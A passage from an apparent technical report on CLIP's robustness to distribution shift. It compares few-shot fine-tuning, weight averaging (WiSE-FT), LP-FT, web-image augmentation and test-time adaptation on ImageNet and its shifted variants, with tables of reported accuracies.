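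### Noise from few examples

A single photograph is a poor guide to its class. Bensaid and colleagues model a class's images as scattered around their true average with variance σ², so the average of *n* photographs has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*. They estimate that a class name is as informative to CLIP as about four photographs, which puts the text vector's error at about σ²/4. Radford and colleagues found much the same across their datasets, where zero-shot CLIP matched a logistic regression trained on four images per class.

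| Expected squared error (multiples of σ²) | 1 photograph | 16 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Text vector alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Replacing the text vector with one photograph per class makes the error four times as large, while using 16 photographs cuts it to a quarter. This explains why CLIP got worse when Radford and colleagues replaced the class names with a single example, and why methods that keep the text vectors do better at one shot. These figures imply a break-even point of about four photographs per class, but that is only approximate for ImageNet, where logistic regression needed 16 to match zero-shot CLIP.

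Noise alone can't produce a gain on ImageNet together with a loss on ImageNet-R, because a badly estimated class vector should lower accuracy on both. A loss caused by noise should also disappear with more training photographs, but the linear classifiers fitted to all of ImageNet, with up to 1,300 images per class, still lost accuracy on renditions.

The calculation changes if renditions have a different average from photographs. Let *D* be the distance between the two averages. For renditions, the expected squared error of the photographs' average is then

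$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + D^2$$

and only the first term shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose that $D^2$ is 0.3σ² and that the text vector is equally good for photographs and renditions, with an error of 0.25σ² (both assumptions are invented). Sixteen photographs have an error of 0.36σ² on renditions, and an unlimited number have 0.30σ². Both are worse than the text vector, although the 16 photographs are much better than it on ImageNet.

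Chance also affects which cues appear in a few-shot classifier's training photographs. If 30% of hummingbird photographs show all or part of a feeder, a single random photograph has a 30% chance of including one, and the classifier can't tell the bird from the feeder. A set of 16 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one photograph with a feeder, and contains about five on average. Extra photographs average out random variations such as an odd camera angle, but they also make a systematic cue more likely to appear.

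### Lost concepts

Fine-tuning may also make the encoder lose abilities it learned in pre-training. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, 2023) reports that most methods that retrain the whole model leave it much worse at recognising concepts from other tasks. But ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A contain ImageNet's own classes, so this loss could lower accuracy on them only if it affected something else, such as the ability to recognise objects in different artistic styles.

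Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for features that distinguish robust encoders from non-robust ones. They compared 39 models, including zero-shot CLIP models, the same models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and non-robust models trained only on ImageNet images. In many robust models, a few entries of the image vector were far larger than the rest. These *outlier features* can be detected with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was far above 3 in many zero-shot models, fell after fine-tuning, and was about 3 in the non-robust models.

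This is a correlation, and Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produce both the outlier features and the robustness. Their results don't imply that restoring the large values would restore accuracy on ImageNet-R.

They also counted the concepts each model encodes, using 63,305 images that illustrate 1,197 colours, textures, objects and scenes. A model encodes a concept if some direction in its feature space separates the images with the concept from those without it. Zero-shot models encoded more concepts than fine-tuned ones. Depending on the backbone, 77 to 105 of the zero-shot model's concepts were missing from both the fine-tuned model and a model trained on ImageNet labels.

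But the number of concepts a model encoded did not correspond to its robustness. Some CLIP models trained only on ImageNet's images and their original web captions encoded about as many concepts as robust models but had no effective robustness. Learning from captions seems to produce many concepts whether or not the model is robust. So although fine-tuning does reduce the number of concepts, this is a poor explanation for the loss of robustness.

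There is little evidence that few-shot prompt learning makes CLIP lose concepts. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's active concepts before and after MaPLe trained on a few images per class from half of ImageNet's classes. On average, about 11 concepts per class were highly active both before and after training, 0.02 only before and 0.12 only after. Accuracy on those classes still rose from 69.9% to 73.8%. MaPLe had mostly connected existing concepts to different classes. Lim and colleagues did not run this comparison on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, and their sparse autoencoder learned its concepts from unadapted CLIP, so it may miss new ones.

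### Where the two classifiers disagree

For the frozen-encoder case, Wortsman and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier fitted to all of ImageNet. They averaged the two sets of class scores and looked at images on which the classifiers disagreed. With only two classes, the average picks the class chosen by the classifier with the larger *margin*, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If zero-shot CLIP scores "goldfish" 2 points above "lemon" and the fitted classifier scores "lemon" 1 point above "goldfish", the average picks "goldfish".

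In these disagreements, the fitted classifier was correct more often on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while zero-shot CLIP was correct more often on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The margins followed a similar pattern, with the fitted classifier more confident on ImageNet and zero-shot CLIP more confident under distribution shift.

The fitted classifier has evidently learned something that is present in ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but weaker in the other sets. This could be cues or labelling habits, but not random noise in the weights, which wouldn't systematically favour one test set over another. A control experiment also counts against noise. When two linear classifiers were fitted to different halves of ImageNet, it was much rarer for exactly one of them to be right than it was with zero-shot CLIP and a fitted classifier.

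### Frozen encoders, fine-tuning and the few-shot gap

When the encoder is frozen, the best-supported explanation for losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is that the classifier relies on cues specific to ImageNet. Labelling habits probably add to the gains on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and noise matters most at one or two shots. The 16-shot linear classifier is consistent with this explanation, because almost all of its gains over the 80-phrase ensemble it started from were on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

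Fine-tuning can suffer from all of these and also from feature distortion, which best explains why starting from a random head does so much damage. At 16 shots, full fine-tuning from the text vectors with a very low learning rate improved accuracy on all four shifted sets, which is consistent with a good initial head and small steps limiting distortion. FLYP's loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A is harder to explain. A bad initial head can't be the reason, because FLYP also starts from zero-shot CLIP.

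Most of the direct evidence comes from models trained on all of ImageNet, so three experiments would help settle what happens with few-shot training. The first would measure how far 16-shot fine-tuning moves CLIP's features for renditions compared with those for ordinary photographs. The second would use the rankings from *Spuriosity Rankings* to choose 16 training photographs per class with weak spurious cues, then test whether accuracy on ImageNet-A falls less. The third would score zero-shot and few-shot CLIP on both the original and the corrected ImageNet labels, which would show how much of the few-shot gain comes from learning quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

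## Which methods improve ImageNet and shifted accuracy together?

Some methods raise CLIP's accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but the best choice depends on how much labelled data is available. With the full ImageNet training set, averaging the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP works well. With only 16 images per class, weight averaging gains much less, and adding captioned images from the web helps more. Web images barely improve accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the largest gains come from methods that adapt CLIP to the test images.

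### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune CLIP in the usual way and then average the result with the model they started from, a method they call WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ holds all the weights of zero-shot CLIP and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned model, the new weights are

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α to 0 gives zero-shot CLIP, and 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than CLIP. Trying another α does not require retraining.

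If training changed only the linear classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. Both models compute the same image vector $f$, so

$$f^{\top}\left[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\right] = (1-\alpha)\,f^{\top}W_0 + \alpha\,f^{\top}W_1$$

The average tends to follow whichever classifier is more confident, and each one is more confident on the kind of image it handles better.

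This equation doesn't hold once fine-tuning has changed the encoder, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights produces a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging probably works here because the fine-tuned model starts from zero-shot CLIP and stays close enough to it that accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two models. Why accuracy remains high along that line is still an open theoretical question.

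The table shows results for models trained on all of ImageNet, with α = 0.5 for the averaged ones.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning, averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
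| ViT-L/14, linear classifier, averaged | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning, averaged | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/16, linear classifier, averaged | 78.2 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 51.2 | 61.0 |

For ViT-L/14, fine-tuning lowers CLIP's ImageNet-A accuracy by 12 points. Averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot models raises it to 2 points above zero-shot CLIP, and ImageNet accuracy also rises slightly above the fine-tuned model's. Choosing between the two models by a coin flip for each image would give only about 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.6% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, the averaged model is nearly tied with zero-shot CLIP, scoring 0.4 points higher.

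Averaging restores only part of CLIP's effective robustness. Measured against the logit trend of Andreassen and colleagues, ViT-L/14's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is +5.8 points before fine-tuning, −0.1 after fine-tuning and +1.8 after averaging. The averaged model is still the most accurate of the three on ImageNet-V2, by 2.7 points.

Averaging with equal weights works less well for some models. It raises ALIGN's average accuracy on the shifted sets by 3.4 points over fine-tuning alone, but lowers its ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points. For ViT-H, it adds 2.3 points under shift and loses 2.5 on ImageNet. Setting ViT-H's α to 0.8 keeps nearly all of the gain under shift and loses at most 0.2 points on ImageNet.

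Wortsman and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and other training settings, but no setting they varied beat the best averaged models. Only other ways of averaging weights came as close. One of these keeps a running average during training, starting from $\mu_0 = \theta_0$ and updating it at each step *t* by

$$\mu_t = \beta\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\theta_t$$

After *T* steps, the zero-shot weights still make up a share $\beta^T$ of this average. It is therefore the same as WiSE-FT with α = 1 − $\beta^T$, using an average of the training checkpoints instead of the last checkpoint.

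### Averaging with few photographs

With 16 photographs per class, averaging a linear classifier with the zero-shot one improves accuracy on the shifted sets but reduces it on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues averaged the two at equal weights. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.74% to 71.97% and raised average accuracy over four shifted sets from 60.29% to 60.73%. Over three runs, the rise was 0.47 points with a standard error of 0.06, so it is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

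Averaging had little accuracy to recover, because the plain 16-shot classifier had lost accuracy only on ImageNet-A, by about 1 point relative to the 80-phrase ensemble it started from. Averaging raised accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 0.5 on ImageNet-R, but lowered it by 0.6 on ImageNet-V2.

Averaging gave a better tradeoff with fewer training images. At 4 shots, it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 0.7, compared with a 1.8-point drop and a 0.4-point gain at 16 shots.

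Wortsman and colleagues ran their own 16-shot test with ViT-B/16. The averaged linear classifier scored 73.0% on ImageNet and 77.6% on ImageNet-R, and the averaged fully fine-tuned model scored 72.4% and 78.5%. Both beat CoOp, which scored 71.7% and 75.3%. However, the zero-shot ensemble also scores 77.6% on ImageNet-R, so the averaged linear classifier did not improve on zero-shot accuracy there.

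An appendix to the same paper trains only linear classifiers, using 1 to 50 images per class on seven datasets, including ImageNet. With one image per class, zero-shot CLIP was better than the trained classifier, and averages close to zero-shot CLIP did well. With more images, a higher α was better. These experiments measured accuracy on each task's own test images, so they support averaging when labels are scarce but don't show how it affects accuracy under distribution shift.

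### Training the classifier before the encoder

LP-FT, or linear probing then fine-tuning, is the remedy that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory of feature distortion. It has two steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features.
2. Starting from that classifier, fine-tune the whole network.

Starting from a trained classifier limits the distortion, though fine-tuning on all of ImageNet still cost CLIP about 5 points on ImageNet-R.

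The method is poorly suited to few-shot training if the classifier starts from random weights, because random weights discard the information in the class names. Starting from the text vectors gives a good classifier without the first step.

A milder version of the idea is to give the classifier a higher learning rate than the encoder. Wang and colleagues used 10⁻³ for the classifier and 10⁻⁶ for the encoder. Compared with using 10⁻⁶ for both, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of 16-shot full fine-tuning from 71.88% to 72.81% and left the shifted average unchanged at 61.3%.

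### Penalties for moving away from zero-shot CLIP

Another approach limits the change during training by adding a penalty to the loss. KgCoOp (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) trains context vectors as CoOp does, but penalises the squared distance between each resulting class vector $w_j$ and the vector $t_j$ from a handwritten phrase:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert w_j - t_j\rVert^2$$

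PromptSRC trains prompts in both encoders, applies penalties to the text vectors, image vectors and predicted probabilities, and averages the prompts from different epochs. CLAP (Silva-Rodríguez et al.) trains the class vectors directly and gives each class its own penalty strength, which is higher for classes that zero-shot CLIP already recognises well in the training images.

Penalties and weight averaging are related. Suppose that the training loss along one direction in weight space is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w - w_1)^2$, where $w_1$ is the fitted value and $h$ measures how strongly the training data constrain it. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w - w_0)^2$ moves the minimum to

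$$w = \frac{h w_1 + \lambda w_0}{h + \lambda}$$

This is an average of the old and new values with α = *h*/(*h* + λ). A penalty therefore has little effect in directions where the data constrain the weights strongly, whereas WiSE-FT uses the same α in every direction. If a cue such as a bird feeder strongly predicts the class in the training photographs, a penalty may leave the classifier's reliance on it nearly intact, while averaging the old and new weights equally halves the change from fine-tuning. This explanation is only a sketch, but it fits what Wortsman and colleagues found when they fine-tuned the whole encoder, which is that no strength of such a penalty matched WiSE-FT.

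In the 16-shot comparison by Wang and colleagues, CLAP did worse than their own unpenalised linear classifier. It scored 73.09% on ImageNet and averaged 59.78% on the shifted sets, against 73.74% and 60.29% for their classifier. On ImageNet-R it was 1.2 points worse. The starting text may explain the gap. Their classifier starts from 80 phrases, and if CLAP's published code uses fewer, its penalty holds the weights near a weaker starting point.

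Prompt penalties have more support from the fairly even gains of EvoPrompt, though those gains shrink against a stronger text baseline.

R-Adapter, by Kim and colleagues, makes the average part of the design. It adds a trained linear map $A$ after a frozen layer with weights $W_0$, and a factor *s* scales its effect:

$$W = W_0 + sAW_0 = (1-s)\,W_0 + s\,(W_0 + AW_0)$$

The right-hand side is WiSE-FT applied to one layer, with *s* in place of α. R-Adapter also switches adapters off at random during training and keeps a running average of their weights. The adapters are linear, so they can be merged into the original layers after training, and the adapted model runs as fast as CLIP.

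### Training only the top layers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 image encoder on 16 photographs per class. Fine-tuning only the last four of its 12 blocks gave 74.29% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 61.21% on the shifted sets. Fine-tuning all 12 blocks gave 72.81% and 61.29%.

They conclude that partial fine-tuning is better for both ImageNet and shifted accuracy, but these figures support only the ImageNet claim. The shifted averages are nearly tied because gains on some datasets offset losses on others. Training the top four blocks instead of all 12 raised accuracy by 1.0 point on ImageNet-V2 and 0.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, but lowered it by 0.9 each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Both losses also appear in the averages of three runs, where each exceeds three standard errors.

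Partial training helps much more with FLYP's contrastive loss. Training only the top four blocks of each encoder instead of all of them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, but raised ImageNet-R from 74.43% to 78.02% and ImageNet-A from 45.75% to 51.79%. FLYP's drop in ImageNet-A accuracy at 16 shots therefore depends on changes to the lower blocks. Training the top five blocks instead of four lowered the shifted average from 61.33% to 59.90%.

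### Adding captioned images from the web

Few-shot training on ImageNet photographs can't teach CLIP much about drawings or toys, because the training set contains almost none. Wang and colleagues added such images by searching LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, for captions that contain a class name. For each class, they kept up to 500 images whose captions were most similar to the class name. This produced 471,876 images, about 30 times the 16,000 labelled photographs.

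The table shows how web images changed 16-shot results. SWAT is another method that retrieves web images and trains in two stages.

| 16-shot accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72.81 | 65.62 | 78.40 | 51.89 | 49.27 | 61.29 |
| Top four blocks | 74.29 | 66.66 | 77.54 | 50.99 | 49.66 | 61.21 |
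| Top four blocks, perturbed features | 74.87 | 67.24 | 79.31 | 50.49 | 50.29 | 61.83 |
| Top four blocks, web images | 73.46 | 67.05 | 80.99 | 51.16 | 53.96 | 63.54 |
| SWAT | 73.27 | 66.48 | 81.06 | 51.30 | 54.84 | 63.42 |
| SRAPF | 76.44 | 69.20 | 81.33 | 52.19 | 54.78 | 64.38 |

Adding web images to partial fine-tuning gained 4.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.5 on ImageNet-R, but only 0.4 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.2 on ImageNet-A. Over three runs, the gain on ImageNet-A was 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.3, so it may be somewhat larger than the 0.2 points from one run. The pattern still suggests that web images supply styles missing from ImageNet. If so, the gains may come from a smaller shift between training and test images rather than from CLIP handling unfamiliar images better.

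Web images alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points. Some have wrong labels, since a search for "lemon" also finds a lemon-coloured umbrella, and the number of images varies between classes. SRAPF, the full method, handles this by training in two stages:

1. Fine-tune the top four blocks and the classifier on the labelled photographs and the web images together.
2. Continue with the labelled photographs alone, adding a perturbed copy of each one's features.

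The perturbation is a small change that makes the correct answer harder to find. For an image's features $x$ with label $y$, it repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, y)\right)$$

ten times, where η is the step size, and keeps every entry within 0.01 of its original value. The model then trains to classify both the original and the perturbed features correctly.

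SRAPF scores 76.44% on ImageNet and averages 64.38% on the shifted sets. Both scores are the highest of any 16-shot method in the comparison. It beats CuPL's zero-shot descriptions by 6.8 points on ImageNet and 4.3 on the shifted average, so better text can't explain its gains. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, measured against the straight-line trend, is +4.6 points, above the plain linear classifier's +3.4 but below the +6.3 of zero-shot CLIP with 80 phrases.

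Perturbing the features contributes little to this gain. After the first stage, the model scored about 73.5% on ImageNet and 63.5% on the shifted sets. A second stage of training on the labelled photographs without perturbation raised these scores to 75.82% and 64.16%, and perturbation added another 0.6 and 0.2 points. Most of the gain comes from the web images and from finishing training on clean labels.

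SRAPF barely helps on ImageNet-A, where it ties with full fine-tuning without any web images. Over three runs, SRAPF averages 52.05% and full fine-tuning averages 51.86%.

The comparison also slightly favours SRAPF, because the shifted test sets may have influenced the choice of the top four blocks. Four blocks gave the highest shifted average once web images were added, but ImageNet accuracy alone would have selected the top two, which scored 75.06%. SRAPF's two stages took 4.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.4 hours for partial fine-tuning.

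### From one image per class, and beyond ImageNet

Singh and colleagues tested several remedies with even less data, down to one ImageNet photograph per class. These included LP-FT, WiSE-FT and Model Soups, which averages the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings.

The reported improvements are relative to MSN, a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet's images without labels. By that standard, every method applied to CLIP improved robustness on ImageNet. A user who already has zero-shot CLIP needs a comparison with that model instead, so the table converts the reported figures into accuracies. It adds each gain to MSN's accuracy and inverts the paper's effective-robustness baseline to recover ImageNet accuracy. The converted figures are this report's own calculations.

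| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy / shifted average (%) | 1 image per class | 5 images | About 13 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68 / 57.4 | 68 / 57.4 | 68 / 57.4 |
| LP-FT | 31 / 23.2 | 60 / 39.7 | 69 / 44.7 |
| Model Soups | 30 / 23.8 | 58 / 42.0 | 66 / 47.5 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 69 / 57.9 | 70 / 58.2 | 72 / 58.4 |

Of WiSE-FT, LP-FT and Model Soups, only WiSE-FT beats zero-shot CLIP on the shifted sets, and by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. LP-FT and Model Soups do far worse because both start from a classifier learned from the photographs alone. With about 13 images per class, LP-FT matches zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but is 13 points behind on the shifted sets, much like the few-shot classifiers of Radford and colleagues.

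The other two datasets are harder for CLIP. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, and the test images come from cameras not used in training. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue, some with tumours, and the test images come from a different hospital. Zero-shot CLIP has 16.8% accuracy on the shifted iWildCam images and 51.6% on the shifted Camelyon images, where guessing would give 50%.

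Most methods for improving robustness failed to do so in at least one low-data setting on these datasets. On Camelyon with 7,500 images per class, LP-FT applied to CLIP was 3.2 points less accurate than MSN under shift, and Model Soups was 0.8 points less accurate. Both beat MSN when trained on the full dataset, so a method that works with the full dataset may not work with less data.

On iWildCam, WiSE-FT was the only remedy that improved CLIP's robustness at every data size. With a tenth of the training data, it reached 31.6% under shift, compared with 23.9% for LP-FT. Singh and colleagues also list WiSE-FT as the best choice on Camelyon, but there they selected α = 1, which means no averaging. At α = 0.5, average accuracy under shift in the low-data settings was 60.0%, far below the fine-tuned model's 87.7%. Averaging with zero-shot CLIP probably helps only if zero-shot CLIP has learned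 something useful for the task. It classifies camera-trap animals poorly but well above chance, whereas on tissue images it is close to chance.

### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation uses no labelled images. It adjusts CLIP, or CLIP's predictions, using the unlabelled images that it has to classify. TPT, an early method of this kind, treats each test image separately:

1. Make 64 versions of the image with random changes such as cropping.
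2. Keep the 10% of versions on which CLIP is most confident.
3. Average their class probabilities, and adjust the prompt vectors to make the average more confident.
4. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

Confidence here means low entropy. For averaged probabilities $\bar{p}_1, \dots, \bar{p}_K$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{p}_k \ln \bar{p}_k$$

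which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 such methods in one codebase with ViT-B/16. The table shows five. ZERO takes a vote among CLIP's confident predictions on different versions of an image and trains nothing. TPS adjusts each class vector slightly. DoTA keeps running statistics on the images assigned to each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is in the test data.

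| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one phrase | 66.72 | 60.86 | 73.98 | 47.87 | 46.08 | 57.20 |
| TPT | 68.85 | 63.06 | 76.52 | 52.12 | 47.94 | 59.91 |
| ZERO | 68.94 | 63.26 | 76.67 | 56.08 | 47.72 | 60.93 |
| TPS | 70.29 | 64.01 | 79.30 | 58.44 | 50.28 | 63.01 |
| DoTA | 70.70 | 63.74 | 77.66 | 58.43 | 50.27 | 62.53 |
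| OnZeta | 71.12 | 63.34 | 75.48 | 48.55 | 52.06 | 59.86 |

TPS gains 5.8 points on the shifted average and 3.6 on ImageNet, whereas few-shot methods usually gain more on ImageNet. It never trains on ImageNet photographs, so it can't learn cues specific to them. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is +6.2 points, close to zero-shot CLIP's +7.0.

The largest gain is on ImageNet-A, where TPS scores 10.6 points higher than zero-shot CLIP and 6 points higher than SRAPF. Objects in ImageNet-A are often small or in cluttered scenes, and some random crops will show them more clearly. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre doesn't help CLIP, so the benefit probably depends on comparing many crops and discarding the unclear ones. Web images help most on drawings and renditions, so cropping and web images seem to address different weaknesses.

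CuPL improves only the text and averages 60.04% on the same shifted sets, slightly more than TPT and only 0.9 points less than ZERO. The choice of baseline therefore again affects how large the gains from TPT and ZERO appear. TPS and DoTA remain clearly ahead of CuPL.

Huang and colleagues found that the gains come mainly from using many versions of each image and filtering out the low-confidence ones. Increasing the number of versions added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and the confidence filter added roughly 3.0 and 7.8 points, respectively. Running 20 training steps per image instead of one added about 4 points for TPT but took 15 times as long.

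Resetting the model between images is essential for TPT. When changes carried over from one image to the next, accuracy dropped below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. CLIP was training on its own predictions, so it reinforced its early mistakes. The best type of method varied with the test. Methods that store information from earlier test images did best on datasets of specific categories, such as pets or aircraft, while adjusting the encoder's normalisation layers worked best on blurred or noisy images.

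*To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared TPT's predictions before and after adaptation. More than 90% of the adaptations on ImageNet either turned a right answer into a wrong one or didn't change whether the answer was right. The paper's method, CAS, skips the adaptation and keeps the zero-shot prediction when CLIP gives similar predictions for the confident versions and the original image.

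Skipping 85% of the adaptations changed TPT's ImageNet accuracy from 68.88% to 69.03% and cut the total time from 7.76 hours to 2.55. CLIP still has to process all 64 versions of every image before an adaptation can be skipped, which takes 1.65 hours without any adaptation. The time saved is therefore much smaller for methods that were already fast, such as STS, which adjusts only a few parameters and went from 2.03 hours to 1.68.

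### Choosing settings without shifted images

Tuning any of these methods' settings on the shifted sets would defeat the purpose of testing on them. Tuning for the best ImageNet accuracy is legitimate but can select a model that is less robust to distribution shift, as the learning-rate results for full fine-tuning showed.

α can be fixed in advance, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For the two backbones in the WiSE-FT table, the best α would have raised the average on the shifted sets by at most 0.5 points more than α = 0.5. The gain can be larger on individual sets. For fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, an α near 0.3 would have added 2.4 points on ImageNet-A.

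Another option is to accept slightly lower ImageNet accuracy to stay closer to zero-shot CLIP, by picking the smallest α whose ImageNet accuracy is within 1 point of the best. The table applies this rule to the published results for models trained on all of ImageNet.

| | α chosen by the rule | Shifted average at that α (%) | Highest shifted average at any α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning | 0.50 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
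| ViT-B/16, linear classifier | 0.60 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| ViT-L/14, linear classifier | 0.60 | 75.7 | 75.9 |

The rule uses only ImageNet accuracy, yet it comes within 0.6 points of the best shifted average in all four cases. The author chose the 1-point tolerance after seeing these results, so it needs testing on other models.

Singh and colleagues choose the learning rate by the same principle. Among settings that fit the training images almost perfectly and do well on validation images, they generally use the one with the smallest learning rate because it changes the model least.

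A few-shot user doesn't have ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Setting aside 4 of the 16 photographs per class would provide 4,000 images for validation, enough to measure an accuracy of 75% to within about 1.3 points. Comparing values of α on the same images is more precise, because the models agree on most of the images.

Wang and colleagues suggest building a validation set from retrieved web images, which would contain styles that ImageNet lacks. Such a set would probably favour methods that do well on drawings and other renditions. It would be less useful for predicting accuracy on ImageNet-A, whose images are ordinary photographs of difficult scenes.

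## Is zero-shot CLIP robust, or had it seen similar images?

Much of zero-shot CLIP's lead over standard ImageNet models on ImageNet-R comes from training on drawings, toys and other renditions. CLIP models trained only on photographs keep the leads on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, so those leads need another explanation. A few-shot method that loses accuracy on one of these sets may therefore have lost a different capability from a method that loses accuracy on another.

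### New to one model and familiar to the other

Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on what the model trained on. ImageNet-R includes drawings, which ImageNet's annotators left out, so it is new to a standard ImageNet model. It is much less new to CLIP, which trained on images from the web, where drawings are common.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured how common renditions are in LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with duplicates removed, and in ImageNet's training set. They labelled 19,000 LAION-200M images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. Depending on how strict the classifiers were, renditions made up 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION-200M, or at least 16 million images, and 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set, or at most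 about 15,000.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders can't run the same count on them. Most of the evidence below comes from CLIP models that researchers trained on public image datasets.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet model in many ways besides its training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the choice of training images, learning from captions, classifying with text prompts, and the contrastive loss.

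Taori and colleagues had already ruled out size, since their networks trained on parts of ImageNet stayed on the usual trend line.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. They traced ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder on this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, once with captions and CLIP's contrastive loss and once with class labels and an ordinary classifier.

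The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2. Measured against the logit trend of Andreassen and colleagues, its effective robustness was about +1 point, compared with +6 to +7 for OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

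The captions seem to have been worse than labels for learning ImageNet's classes. When the team replaced each caption with "a photo of a" followed by the class name, ImageNet accuracy rose to 50.5%, close to the ordinary classifier's 48.7%.

Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. CLIP's accuracy varied considerably across more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect. Models trained with other contrastive methods on ImageNet's images, without captions, had little or no effective robustness.

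The remaining possible explanation was the choice of training images, which the team tested with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP trained on this set is more robust than ImageNet models. The team first trained an image encoder on the pictures alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million images and trained an ordinary classifier on those. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although its training used no language model.

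Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution, and that captions help mainly by making a varied dataset easy to collect. The experiments support the first claim well, at least at this scale, but they don't show which property of the images matters. YFCC-15M might produce more robust models because its photographs are more varied, or because it contains pictures like those in the test sets.

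### Duplicates and near neighbours

Training images can resemble test images to different degrees. A *duplicate* is the same picture, perhaps cropped or resized. A *near neighbour* is a different picture with much the same content and style, such as another pencil sketch of a sitting dog. Pictures can also share only a *style*, as a sketch of a dog and a sketch of a teapot do.

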